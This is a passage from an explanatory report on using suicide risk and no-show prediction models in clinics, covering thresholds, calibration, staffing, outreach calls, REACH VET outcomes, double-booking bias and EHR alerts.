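The clinic can help more people by buying a better model or by making its calls more effective, for example by offering an appointment the same week. Training the nurses may well be cheaper than replacing the software.

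### Which event to count

The answer also depends on whether the clinic is trying to predict suicide attempts or suicide deaths. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, calculated how accurate a model must be for outreach to be cost-effective. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, report the study's results for a model with 95% specificity. A phone call with safety planning, which means writing down with the patient what to do in a crisis, needs a positive predictive value of 0.8% for attempts or 0.07% for deaths. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that takes far more staff time, needs 1.7% for attempts or 0.2% for deaths.

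REACH VET's 5.2% for attempts and deaths together is well above the 0.8% threshold, but its 0.054% for deaths alone is just below the 0.07% threshold. The comparison is rough because Ross's group modelled primary care patients, not veterans, but it shows that the same list and call can meet only one of the two thresholds. The thresholds are based on value for money, so a clinic would still have to consider how patients feel about an unexpected call.

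*The threshold model revisited* makes the more general point that the threshold depends on how one defines the condition. The clinic should therefore define the condition as the event the action is meant to prevent, within the period in which the action could prevent it. For a phone call, an attempt within 90 days is a reasonable choice. Detention could at best prevent an attempt while it lasts, and the clinic's 90-day score doesn't estimate the probability of an attempt in that shorter period.

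### Whether the probability is right

The rule compares p with a fixed number, so the model needs to be well calibrated and also rank patients correctly by risk. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 2% of the patients given a probability of 2% go on to have the event.

Calibration can fail when a model is used in a new place. Oxford researchers used Swedish records to build OxSATS, a tool that estimates the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm. In *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) tested it on 16,130 people who had gone to an English hospital after harming themselves. It ranked them well by risk, but the number of suicides was only 57% of what it predicted. An English clinic that copied a 2% threshold from Sweden would have acted, on average, at a real risk of about 1.1%. The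 researchers corrected the problem by adjusting the formula to fit the English data.

Predictions can be least accurate for the patients with the highest scores, for whom staff would be most tempted to take drastic action. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Simon's models in which the predictions of suicide death were two to four times too high for patients in the top 0.5% of scores. The clinic should check predictions against its own recent records before it sets any threshold, and repeat the check when the model or the patients change.

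### Why the formula cannot authorise detention

Readers who think a life is worth far more than 1,000 points can change the number, but if preventing an attempt counts as 100,000 points and nothing else changes, the threshold for detention falls from 60% to 0.6%. Following the formula would then mean locking up the average patient on the REACH VET list, and many patients who were never on it.

The formula goes wrong partly because it compares detention with doing nothing. The clinic has gentler options, so it should compare detention with the best of them. Suppose that a voluntary assessment prevents 40% of attempts and does 10 points of harm, and that detention would prevent only another 10% of attempts and do another 290 points of harm. If an attempt counts as 1,000 points, no probability of an attempt is high enough to justify the extra harm. If it counts as 100,000 points, however, the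 threshold is 2.9%, and the average patient on the list would still be detained.

Anyone who wants to detain more people can therefore justify it by raising one number in the formula. The formula works well for ruling actions out. If a welfare check fails the formula's test even with generous assumptions, the clinic can drop it as a response to the score. The clinic should not use the formula to rule detention in, because detention still requires a clinician's authority.

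The same applies to withholding treatment, where a mistake can be fatal. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts which patients in neurological intensive care will die in hospital. Nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high risk survived to discharge, even though death is far more common in intensive care than suicide is in an outpatient clinic. The paper concludes that the model's threshold should not trigger any limit on treatment.

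### Turning alerts into hours

A threshold that makes sense for patients may still produce more alerts than the staff can handle. The calculation is simple:

hours per week = alerts per week × minutes per alert / 60

Kline-Simon and colleagues estimated the number of alerts from 1.4 million mental health visits between October 2016 and September 2017, in a region where Kaiser Permanente had 4.3 million members. They used only past records, so no clinician received these alerts. The last two columns of the table assume a five-day week and 30 minutes per alert for reading the notes, reaching the patient, talking and writing up the call.

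| Scores flagged | Median alerts per weekday | Alerts per week | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 162 | 810 | 405 |
| Top 1% | 14 | 70 | 35 |
| Top 0.5% | 4 | 20 | 10 |

The top 5% would need about ten full-time staff, and the top 1% would need one. A clinic can also cut the work without moving the threshold. Many patients in the study had repeated visits, and counting only each patient's first visit reduced the median at the top 5% from 162 alerts a day to 2. A clinic that ignores repeat alerts could therefore use a much lower threshold with the same staff, but it might miss a patient who was stable in January and is desperate by June. A sensible compromise is to let a nurse skip a repeat call if someone has spoken to the patient recently and nothing important has changed in the record.

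Health systems have chosen very different cut-offs. *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* describes a Kaiser Permanente pilot in Washington State that flagged the top 5%, but only for patients with upcoming appointments at one clinic. REACH VET flags the top 0.1%, but that cut-off doesn't show whether the next patient down would also benefit from a call.

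The clinic should work out the threshold from benefit and harm and the threshold from staffing, then use the higher one. Suppose its nurses can make 70 calls a week. If only 40 patients have a probability above 2%, the nurses should make 40 calls and spend the remaining time on other work. If 200 patients do, the clinic has to raise the threshold or hire more nurses. If it raises the threshold, managers should record that 130 patients missed a call for lack of staff, so that nobody later concludes from their scores that they didn't need one.

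Shortening the calls to fit everyone in is counterproductive, because a five-minute call will probably prevent fewer attempts than a 30-minute one, which lowers B and raises the threshold. Too many false alerts also wear nurses down, and those who have found nothing wrong in the last 50 calls may take less care over the next.

### Whether clinics should use these scores at all

Psychiatrists argued about false positives long before machine learning. In a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny, 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false, and more than half of the suicides were among patients rated low risk. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) wrote in *Pokorny's complaint* that all later prospective studies had similar results. They wanted services to stop sorting patients by risk and give all of them an adequate standard of care.

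Spittal and colleagues also found the newer algorithms no better than the old questionnaires, and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. A service that reserves treatment for patients with the highest scores gives most of it to people who may not need it, and leaves out most of those who will harm themselves. Spittal's group would instead offer everyone treated in hospital for self-harm an assessment of their needs, treatment for the risk factors that can change, and aftercare that has worked in trials.

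*Self-harm* (2022), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, similarly tells staff not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who should get treatment or be discharged. Read literally, the ban on prediction covers even a score that only prompts a phone call. The guideline is for people who have harmed themselves, but in 2025 NHS England applied the guideline's advice on risk tools to mental health practitioners generally.

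Seyedsalehi and Fazel object that a positive predictive value means little unless we know what will happen to the people flagged. A low value may not be a problem if the consequences are harmless and the extra care has other benefits. They cite an economic model of OxMIS, a tool that estimates the one-year risk of suicide in people with severe mental illness. In the model, using OxMIS with a 1% threshold to direct extra care in England saved money and slightly improved patients' health.

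The 2025 Oxford review by Seyedsalehi and colleagues gave the defenders more evidence. Of the 167 models the group examined, five ranked patients well and had adequate calibration when researchers tested them on new data. These were OxMIS and four models by Simon. The reviewers concluded that blanket criticism of these models' performance was not based on evidence. But their findings are hardly a general endorsement, because researchers had tested only 8% of the models on new data. Every study that developed a model had a high risk of bias, as did all but two of the tests on new data. Those two were both tests of OxMIS.

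The two reviews reached different conclusions largely because they used different measures. The Oxford group judged models by ranking and calibration, while Spittal's group gave more weight to how many flags were correct and how many events the models missed. In Northern California, Simon's model did well by the first standard and badly by the second. Neither standard measures whether patients do better when clinicians use the model.

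The evidence for NICE's ban is also thin. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) point out in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included only two studies. Both compared how well different kinds of staff predicted repeat self-harm using their own judgement, so neither tested a statistical model. The committee relied mainly on its members' experience and saw no need to recommend further research. Fazel helped develop OxMIS and OxSATS and has declared that interest, but the criticism is easy to check and seems right.

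NICE's committee still had good reason to fear that services would use low scores to refuse care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that the concern is valid, but reply that nobody knows whether services refuse care more often with a tool than without one. That is true, but REACH VET shows how large the harm could be. If VHA had treated only the patients on its list, 85.5% of the attempts and deaths would have been among patients it had turned away.

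The critics therefore object mostly to rationing, which a clinic can avoid by using scores only to add to a patient's care, never to reduce it. A patient who scores just below the threshold keeps every appointment and can still ask for help. This works only if the clinic pays for the extra staff hours. If nurses make the calls during time they used to spend with other patients, those patients lose care because of a score they may not know about.

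Offering everyone the same help is better where possible. It is often possible after hospital treatment for self-harm, since the group is fairly small and everyone in it has already shown a need. VHA could not do the same for its 6.3 million patients, because a monthly half-hour call to each would take more than three million hours a month. Someone has to choose whom to call, and a well-calibrated score is a reasonable way to do it as long as the only consequence is an offer of help.

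No one has yet shown how much these offers help. In their 2024 suicide guideline, VA and the US Department of Defense support screening patients with validated tools, but they say that the effects of prediction models still need evaluation. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of one of Simon's models in three US health systems. Clinics start using the model in random order, and the researchers compare suicide attempts per 1,000 visits before and after. When the model flags a patient, the clinician is asked to assess the patient and decides on any treatment. The trial was still under way in early 2026. If it finds no fall in attempts, a better threshold won't make the programme effective, and the clinics will have to change what they do after a flag.

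## Following up cancelled and missed appointments

In two of Simon's 2018 examples, staff follow up an appointment that a high-risk patient has cancelled or missed. This gives a nurse an ordinary reason to call, so she can start by talking about the appointment. If the risk score were her only reason, she would have to start by bringing up suicide.

Clinics also use a no-show score, which estimates how likely a patient is to miss an appointment. Staff use it to decide whom to remind, and most of the research on calling patients concerns these reminders. The score is a poor guide to whether a patient is in danger, since someone who often forgets appointments may be safe.

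### From the missed visit to the closed case

Suppose a patient of the imagined clinic, whose suicide score is above the threshold for a phone call, doesn't arrive for a 10 o'clock visit on Tuesday. At 10.20 the receptionist checks the voicemail and the inbox, finds no message from him and records the visit as missed. The check is worthwhile because when staff at an English hospital trust called patients about appointments, the patients often replied that they had already tried to cancel (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025, *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*).

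The software then compares the patient's latest suicide score with the threshold for a call. Patients below the threshold get the clinic's usual message offering a new date. Any clinician can also add a patient to the list by hand, because the score comes from past records and a therapist may know that the patient lost his job last week.

How soon the nurse should call depends on what happened to the visit. The times below are judgements, since no trial has compared them.

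| What happened | What the clinic does for a patient above the threshold |
|---|---|
| The patient missed the visit without notice | A nurse calls the same day |
| The patient cancelled and took no new date | A nurse calls by the end of the next working day |
| The patient cancelled and rebooked within a week | A nurse reads the notes and calls if anything in them worries her |
| The clinic cancelled | The clinic offers the next free slot, and a nurse calls if the wait is longer than a week |

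REACH VET allows two weeks, which may suit a monthly list but is too slow for a patient who missed an appointment this morning.

The worklist entry should contain everything the nurse needs for the call: the appointment, the private number, any need for an interpreter, the date of the last conversation and the reason for the entry. Each entry also needs a named owner and a deputy. At one service that Laverty's group observed, a single employee made all the calls, so nobody made them when that person was away.

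The patient's own nurse or case manager should call if she is on shift. Otherwise, a colleague trained to talk about suicide should call. The patients interviewed for *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* strongly preferred to discuss their risk with a mental health professional they already knew, and cared most that the person was properly trained.

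The nurse first confirms that she is speaking to the patient and asks whether he can talk privately. She says the clinic missed him this morning and asks how he has been. She offers a new time and asks what would make it easier to come, such as a lift, an interpreter or a video visit. Then she asks directly whether he has thought about suicide. Some patients feared that talking about suicide could bring on suicidal thoughts, but a review of earlier research found that it may reduce them.

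If he asks why she called so quickly, she can say that the clinic uses patients' records to decide whom to call first, and that his records suggested he might be having a hard time. She shouldn't quote the score or call him "high risk", because a probability is hard to explain to someone who has just heard the word "suicide". She shouldn't scold him for missing the visit, or threaten him with the police or discharge from the clinic if he stays away.

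A clinician takes over the call if the patient describes a plan or an intention to act, or if the nurse is worried for a reason she can't name. The nurse stays on the line until the clinician joins. For less urgent answers, Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016) provide a usable timetable in *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*. They shortened the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions about suicidal thoughts, plans and intent, to give a score from 0 to 5. For a score of 1, they recommended a follow-up visit within a month. For a score of 3, meaning some recent thoughts about specific means, they recommended a mental health visit within two weeks. For a score of 5, meaning a current and specific plan, the limit was two business days, or sooner if the clinician thought it necessary, but a patient who plans to act tonight can't wait two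 business days.

The case stays open until the patient attends the new visit, because a patient may agree to a date just to end an awkward call. It can also close if a clinician takes over, if another service confirms that it is seeing him, or if he declines further contact and a clinician who knows him agrees to respect that. The nurse records the reason for closing the case and her name. A patient who never answers needs a separate procedure, and his entry shouldn't expire while the clinic follows it.

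### Reminder calls at an English hospital trust

Laverty's group shows how much can go wrong even when the call is only a reminder. The trust runs ten hospitals for about 850,000 people. It bought a no-show model from a US supplier, which had trained it on American data. The model's weights were then adjusted using about a year and a half of local records. The model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. It scored each appointment from 0 to 1, and staff saw the scores as low, medium or high risk. Clerks and administrators were supposed to call the high-risk patients first, confirm that they were coming and offer help such as transport.

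Nine outpatient services took part from March to June 2024, and four from August to November. Staff made 29,406 calls in total. In the first phase, the services called only between 3% and 39% of the patients they could have called. Non-attendance fell significantly at three of the nine services, but all three were also trying other ways to improve attendance, so the calls may not have caused the fall.

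The strongest evidence for the calls comes from a service where non-attendance fell from 10.0% to 7.2% in the first phase, when it called 39% of its patients, and rose to 10.3% in the second, when it called only 8%. But another service also called 39% of its patients, and its rate fell only from 11.5% to 11.1%. The second phase also overlapped with the summer holidays, when more patients than usual miss appointments.

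One service joined only for the second phase, and the evaluators could compare its patients by risk band.

| Risk band | Patients called | Missed visits before | Missed visits during the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 4.6% | 7.1% |
| Medium | 29% | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| High | 53% | 32.4% | 30.7% |

Only the fall in the medium band was statistically significant. The evaluators assumed that calls couldn't make attendance worse, so they used a one-sided test, which could never count a rise in non-attendance as significant. At another service, non-attendance rose from 20.4% to 22.2% in the first phase, which a two-sided test would have counted as significant. The calls probably didn't cause the rise, but a clinic that tests only for improvement won't detect a change like this.

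The trust had assumed that its staff already called patients and would need no extra resources. Staff training was a one-hour drop-in session about the software. In the first weeks, one employee didn't know which button to press when a patient failed to answer, so they left the names on the list and wrote their notes on a scrap of paper. Most staff ignored the script, including its questions about what help patients needed, and some calls lasted only 20 seconds. Many clerks didn't know how to book an interpreter or transport, and some couldn't change an appointment. One said they hadn't signed up to work in a call centre and called in sick the next day.

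Some staff openly avoided patients who didn't speak English as a first language. All three observers also noticed callers who seemed to skip names that were not obviously British. The supplier had removed sex and ethnicity from the model because of concerns about bias, but the callers could bring the bias back by choosing whom to ring. The imagined clinic should make nurses call patients in list order and record a reason for skipping anyone.

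Some calls also came too late. One service fell behind and started calling the day before the appointment, which left no time to rearrange it. The trust's data analyst recommended calling three days ahead, which gave patients time to respond to a text first. Hospital staff interviewed for *Artificial intelligence machine learning-driven outpatient appointment management*, published in 2025, wanted to call a week ahead, because their calls often came too late to give the slot to someone else.

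The trust kept the model after the pilot. It changed the training, gave services a calculator to estimate the staff time they would need and let each one decide whether to join. The evaluators did not check the model's accuracy. Outsiders have published little about the accuracy of such products, even widely used ones. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about Epic's model, which more than 142 health care organisations use.

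### Trials of reminder calls

Randomised trials give a better idea of what calls can achieve. *Prediction without intervention*, a 2026 article on no-show models, cites a review that found three trials of calls to patients selected by a model. The median relative risk of a missed appointment was 0.61, so in the middle trial the call group missed 39% fewer appointments than the comparison group.

*Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders* (Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier trial of whether calls from staff add anything to automatic reminders. It took place at MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system that serves many poor patients. Between January and September 2022, schedulers called a random selection of internal medicine patients with at least a 15% predicted chance of missing their visit. If a patient mentioned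 an obstacle, the scheduler could offer transport or a remote appointment. *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (Case Western Reserve University, 2023) reported a 36% reduction in no-shows among Black patients who received calls. The university gave no rates for the two groups, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Tarabichi thought that automatic reminders often failed to reach minority patients, who had less access to reliable internet and were more likely to pick up the phone.

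A newer trial, *From prediction to practice* (2026), found no benefit from reminder calls. Researchers assigned high-risk patients with MRI appointments at a university hospital to a call or a control group. Patients in the call group missed 21.9% of appointments, against 22.0% in the control group. Callers reached only 158 of the 274 patients they tried to contact.

The conversations seem to have made no difference to attendance, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Patients who answered the calls missed 18.4% of their appointments, compared with 26.7% for those who didn't, but randomisation should have put a similar share of people who don't answer their phones in the control group. If 42% of the controls were such people and missed 26.7% of their appointments, the other 58% must have missed about 18.5% to produce the control group's overall rate of 22.0%. That is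 almost the same as the rate among patients who answered.

The mixed results may partly reflect what callers could offer. A scheduler in Cleveland could arrange a lift, while a 20-second call in England could only remind patients of an appointment many already knew about.

### Using the same score to double-book

Some clinics use a no-show score to decide which slots to double-book, so that the doctor doesn't sit idle. Two patients who each have a 40% chance of missing their visit will both turn up only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 81% for two patients who each have a 10% chance. Efficient scheduling software will therefore double-book the first pair. But if one of those patients comes, there is a 60% chance that the other will too, and the patient may have to wait despite keeping the appointment.

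Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied the racial effects of this method using data from a large specialty clinic. Scheduling software of this kind tries to minimise a cost:

cost = a × patients' waiting time + b × doctor's overtime + c × doctor's idle time

The clinic sets a, b and c according to how much each kind of time matters to it. Black patients at this clinic had a higher predicted risk of missing appointments, so the software put them into or just after double-booked slots more often than other patients. As a result, they waited about 30% longer.

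Samorani's group changed the first term of the formula to count only the waiting time of the racial group predicted to wait longest, instead of everyone's. This removed the gap at a similar overall cost. Methods that ignored race couldn't achieve both fairness and efficiency, which suggests that deleting race from a model, as the VA and the English trust's supplier did, won't necessarily make its consequences fair.

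Even the corrected method makes some patients wait because of a prediction about them. Under the rule that scores may only add to a patient's care, the imagined clinic would use the no-show score to offer a lift or an extra reminder, and never to choose whom to double-book. If it has to overbook, it can rotate the double-booked slots among all its patients and accept that both patients in a slot will turn up more often. Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, also want safeguards so that predictions increase support and don't restrict access. In their study of a joint replacement clinic, the 20% of visits with the highest scores included about 60% of the no-shows, so a clinic could focus its help on a fairly small group.

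### Calling patients about suicide

HealthPartners, a health system and insurer in Minnesota and Wisconsin, tried using a suicide risk score to decide which patients to call. According to *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, its case managers already looked after members with serious mental illness, addiction or frequent hospital stays. Each week they received a list of members in the top 2.5% of suicide risk, called them and went through the Columbia questions. They had training in using the scale, handling a crisis and talking about risk.

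All but one of the interviewees at HealthPartners named reaching people as the biggest obstacle, and one case manager reached perhaps half of those on her list. The programme at first included members who had never joined case management as well as those who had. When those who had never joined proved hard to reach, managers restricted the calls to people who had been active in case management in the past two years. The share of completed assessments went up, but the programme lost many of the people with the weakest links to care, whom it had set out to find. A clinic that judges its callers by the share of patients they reach gives them the same incentive to leave out people who are hard to reach.

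Some members also appeared on the list week after week. One case manager saw no point in making extra calls to a member she already talked to about suicide twice a month. Managers eventually let staff decide whether to repeat the questions for members who had answered them recently.

The case managers didn't tell members about the model. New patients rarely asked why they were calling, but when one did, the case managers said HealthPartners had a new tool for finding people who might need more support. Not explaining the model probably made the calls less alarming, but it also meant patients couldn't object to how the health system had used their records. The imagined clinic avoids this problem by sending everyone a letter about the scores in advance.

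Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues interviewed 62 patients at HealthPartners and two Kaiser Permanente regions. Fifty thought it acceptable for a health system to contact patients at risk, and many saw it as a sign that someone cared. Thirteen worried that a high score could lead to coercive or inappropriate treatment, or to trouble with the law. Some of these patients had already been hospitalised involuntarily or had police come to their home. One said that the first thing on her mind would be "what are you going to do to me?" The nurse can address this worry at the start of the call by saying that she is calling to see how the patient is and that the patient is free to end the call. Thirteen patients, only one of whom had also worried about treatment or the law, feared that contact could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts.

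These results probably overstate how welcome the calls would be. The 22 patients from one Kaiser region were imagining a system that didn't exist there yet, and most of the others didn't know that a model had flagged them. The researchers invited 146 people, and about half never answered or returned their calls. The 50 who approved of outreach were therefore people willing to talk about suicide with a stranger on the phone for most of an hour.

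Patients also suggested following up a failed call with an email, and then a caring letter that invites the patient to get in touch. Some preferred email from the start, because it would give them time to think before replying.

### Effects on attempts and deaths

Patients may welcome a call even if it does nothing to prevent suicide attempts. The best evidence on attempts comes from REACH VET, but its clinicians also review each veteran's care, so nobody can separate the effect of the calls from that of the rest of the programme.

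Simply comparing veterans before and after a flag would make any programme look good. A recent attempt or hospital stay raises a veteran's score, and many crises pass whether or not anyone calls. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, therefore made three comparisons at once. Among flagged veterans, the share with a documented suicide attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after the flag than in the six months before. For veterans whom the model would have flagged in 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, the fall was 7 points. The evaluators also looked at veterans with slightly lower scores, who were not in the programme in either period. Their falls were 4 points during the programme years and 3 points before. The estimated effect is the difference that remains:

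(10 − 4) − (7 − 3) = 2 percentage points

Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 percentage points. The evaluators called this a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented attempt, but it is a difference in percentage points, so the share of attempts prevented could be larger than the 5% used to calculate the imagined clinic's threshold for a phone call. But the estimate more than doubled after this simple adjustment, which is a reason for caution.

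The programme also reduced the share of appointments that flagged veterans missed by about 1 percentage point, and more of them wrote a new safety plan. They had fewer psychiatric admissions, which is mildly reassuring for patients who fear that a flag leads to a locked ward, although the evaluation didn't separate voluntary from involuntary stays. These gains came even though clinicians never reached many of the veterans. In December 2018, they tried to contact 85.5% of newly flagged veterans and reached 71% of those, or about 61% of the total.

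The evaluation found no effect on deaths, and neither did a longer follow-up. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed veterans for up to two years. The hazard ratio for suicide, which compares how fast suicides occur in two groups, was 1.25 at 12 months and 0.92 at 24 months, where 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval at 24 months was 0.68 to 1.24, which is compatible with anything from about a third fewer suicides to about a quarter more. They calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year, but they had about 250,000 observations for that period.

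It is also possible that the programme really does affect attempts and deaths differently. Compared with people who survive an attempt, those who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often male and are more likely to use lethal methods. Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may work less well for such veterans. Health systems can reasonably say that REACH VET may reduce attempts, but not that it saves lives.

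Outreach can also do harm. In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) randomised 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. One group received only usual care. A second was also offered care management, in which a clinician regularly checked their risk and helped arrange follow-up. The third was offered online lessons in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to manage intense emotions, and a coach encouraged them to practise skills such as slow breathing. Staff ran both programmes mainly through online messages.

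Over 18 months, in groups of almost equal size, 162 patients in usual care harmed themselves or died by self-harm, compared with 172 in care management and 206 in skills training. Care management made no detectable difference. The risk in the skills group was 29% higher than in usual care, with a confidence interval from 2% to 64%, so the increase could be very small or quite large.

The trial doesn't explain the increase. Only 39% of patients offered skills training and 31% of those offered care management actively took part. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* notes that all the patients had access to specialist mental health care, so the results might differ where such care is missing. According to Psychiatric News (2022), Simon and his co-authors concluded that these two low-intensity programmes were no better than usual care, but they didn't see the results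 as an argument against identifying and helping patients at risk.

That conclusion seems fair, but the trial does rule out the common argument that friendly outreach can't hurt. It also shows that involving people doesn't guarantee a good result. The coaches and care managers were mental health clinicians with master's degrees and 14 hours of preparation for the trial. A clinic that plans to send online exercises to flagged patients should first test the exercises against usual care, and measure self-harm as well as participation.

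### Staff calls and automated calls

Automated calls work fairly well as reminders. Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested them at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia in *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients*. All 59,994 patients had a high no-show score and received text reminders, and a random group also got an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule. The call reduced no-shows from 11.3% to 9.6% and raised completed appointments from 75.9% to 77.8%. Completion rose most among Black patients, as in Cleveland, though no staff made these calls. In a survey of 186 patients who had missed a visit, the most common reason, given by 22%, was not knowing about the appointment.

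An older trial of about 12,000 patients, reported by NEJM Clinician in 2010, compared automated calls with calls from staff, which Penn didn't do. Patients missed 23% of appointments without a reminder, 17% after an automated call and 14% after a staff call. The automated call thus reduced missed appointments by two-thirds as much as the staff call, with much less work. A second automated reminder may narrow the gap. *Optimizing Number and Timing of Appointment Reminders* (2018), a trial at 25 primary care clinics, found that sending reminders both three days and one day before a visit worked better than sending either alone, especially for patients at high risk of missing it.

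Newer systems can hold a conversation, but the evidence for them is weaker. In *AI-augmented communication improves HIV PrEP initiation and persistence*, published in 2026, clinics offering drugs that prevent HIV used an AI tool to exchange texts with patients. Those who interacted with it attended 66.1% of their appointments, against 53.9% for those who didn't. The groups weren't randomized, and people who reply to a clinic's texts are probably more likely to turn up anyway, like the MRI patients who answered the phone.

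A hospital heart unit used an AI voice agent to call patients before a procedure. According to *Utilizing an AI-assisted virtual agent for pre-procedural patient calling*, 36.6% of the calls needed no further work from a nurse. For another 37.7%, a nurse made a short call to clarify something, and 12.2% turned into a call with a person. The remaining 13.6% ended early, nearly half of them because of system errors. Saving nurses more than a third of these routine calls is useful, and the system improved during the three-month pilot. But in a call about suicide, a system error could cut a patient off just after he said he had a plan.

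None of these studies tested an automated call to someone at risk of suicide, so good results with reminders don't show that software could replace the nurse after a missed visit. The nurse has to notice a long pause, decide whether "I'm fine" is true and bring in a clinician if it isn't, which a recorded message can't do. A conversational agent might manage some of this, but a clinic would have to show that in a trial, with staff ready to take over. Patients also said they valued the calls because they showed that somebody cared.

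The clinic should automate reminders before a visit, since a person who only reads out a date offers little more than a recording, and save its nurses' time for patients with high suicide scores who miss a visit. Penn's automated call prevented about 15% of no-shows. If it worked equally well for patients with high suicide scores, a nurse who now follows up 20 missed visits each week would have 17, and more time for each call.

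## Prompting a clinician to assess the patient at a visit

Many patients with high suicide risk scores keep their appointments. Because a clinician is already talking to the patient at the visit, an alert can lead to a careful conversation without an unexpected phone call. In Kaiser Permanente's Washington State pilot, clinicians presented the extra questions as "checking in" and didn't mention the alert, according to *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*.

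Many mental health clinics already ask every patient about self-harm. The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) is a nine-item depression form that patients usually fill in before a visit. On the last item, patients rate how often they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A 2 or 3 typically leads to the Columbia scale. That scale covers current thoughts, plans and intent, as well as anything the patient has ever done or prepared to do to end their life, according to *Prevalence of suicide risk among a national sample of individuals*.

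The PHQ-9 item about thoughts of death or self-harm misses many people at risk of suicide. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, a study of teenagers, 67.9% of those who attempted suicide within a year had not reported such thoughts. Some probably had none at the time, and others may have hidden them. A risk score doesn't depend on what a patient is willing to write down, so an alert could prompt the clinician to ask again in person.

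### Pop-up and passive alerts

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an alert has to interrupt the clinician. The six-month trial took place in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. These clinics don't screen every patient for suicide risk, although some, such as those with Huntington's disease, are at increased risk.

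When a patient checked in, software estimated the patient's probability of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. If it was 2% or more, the software randomly assigned the visit to one of two alerts. The pop-up alert opened a window over the patient's record. The passive alert showed the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a summary panel, and the clinician had to hover over them to see the window. In both groups, clinicians could use the window to start the Columbia questions or choose another way to assess the patient. The software flagged 596 of 7,732 visits.

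| | Pop-up alert | Passive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Reviewers found an assessment in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Pop-ups made clinicians about ten times as likely to decide to assess the patient, but the notes contained no assessment for 58 of the 121 decisions to assess. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without recording the answers, and others may have clicked the button just to close the pop-up. A hospital that counted clicks would therefore report almost twice as many assessments as its notes contained.

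A year earlier, when the same clinics had no alert, clinicians documented an assessment at 8% of visits by patients with similar scores. The passive alert therefore seems to have been worse than having no alert. The comparison between years wasn't randomised, so the difference may have another cause. But the same clinicians could receive both kinds of alert, and those who had seen pop-ups for some patients may have assumed that patients without one needed no attention.

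The trial couldn't show whether either alert prevents suicide attempts. The researchers found no record of an attempt, or even of suicidal thoughts, in the 30 days after any of the visits. If the average predicted risk of over 3% had been right, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide. Vanderbilt's records may have missed some attempts, but the model probably also overestimated the risk of neurology patients.

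An earlier test of the model, *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model*, found that staff would have to screen 271 patients in the highest-risk group for each one who attempted suicide. At that rate, Walsh's group would have expected about two attempts, so seeing none would not be unusual. At the same rate, a trial would need about 12,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of attempts.

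Pop-ups also become less effective if every department uses them. Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, held focus groups with 40 clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital. More than half said they already received too many automated alerts, and about a third received more than 20 a week. The imagined clinic should use pop-ups only for the few alerts that require action during the visit.

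### A flag on the schedule

The Washington clinic used a quieter alert, a flag on the clinician's daily schedule. Richards, Yarborough and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care*, checked whether it changed what clinicians did. Clinicians were already supposed to give the Columbia scale to patients who reported frequent thoughts of self-harm on the PHQ-9. The flag was meant to prompt them to give it also to everyone with at least a 3% predicted chance of a suicide attempt within 90 days, regardless of their PHQ-9 answers.

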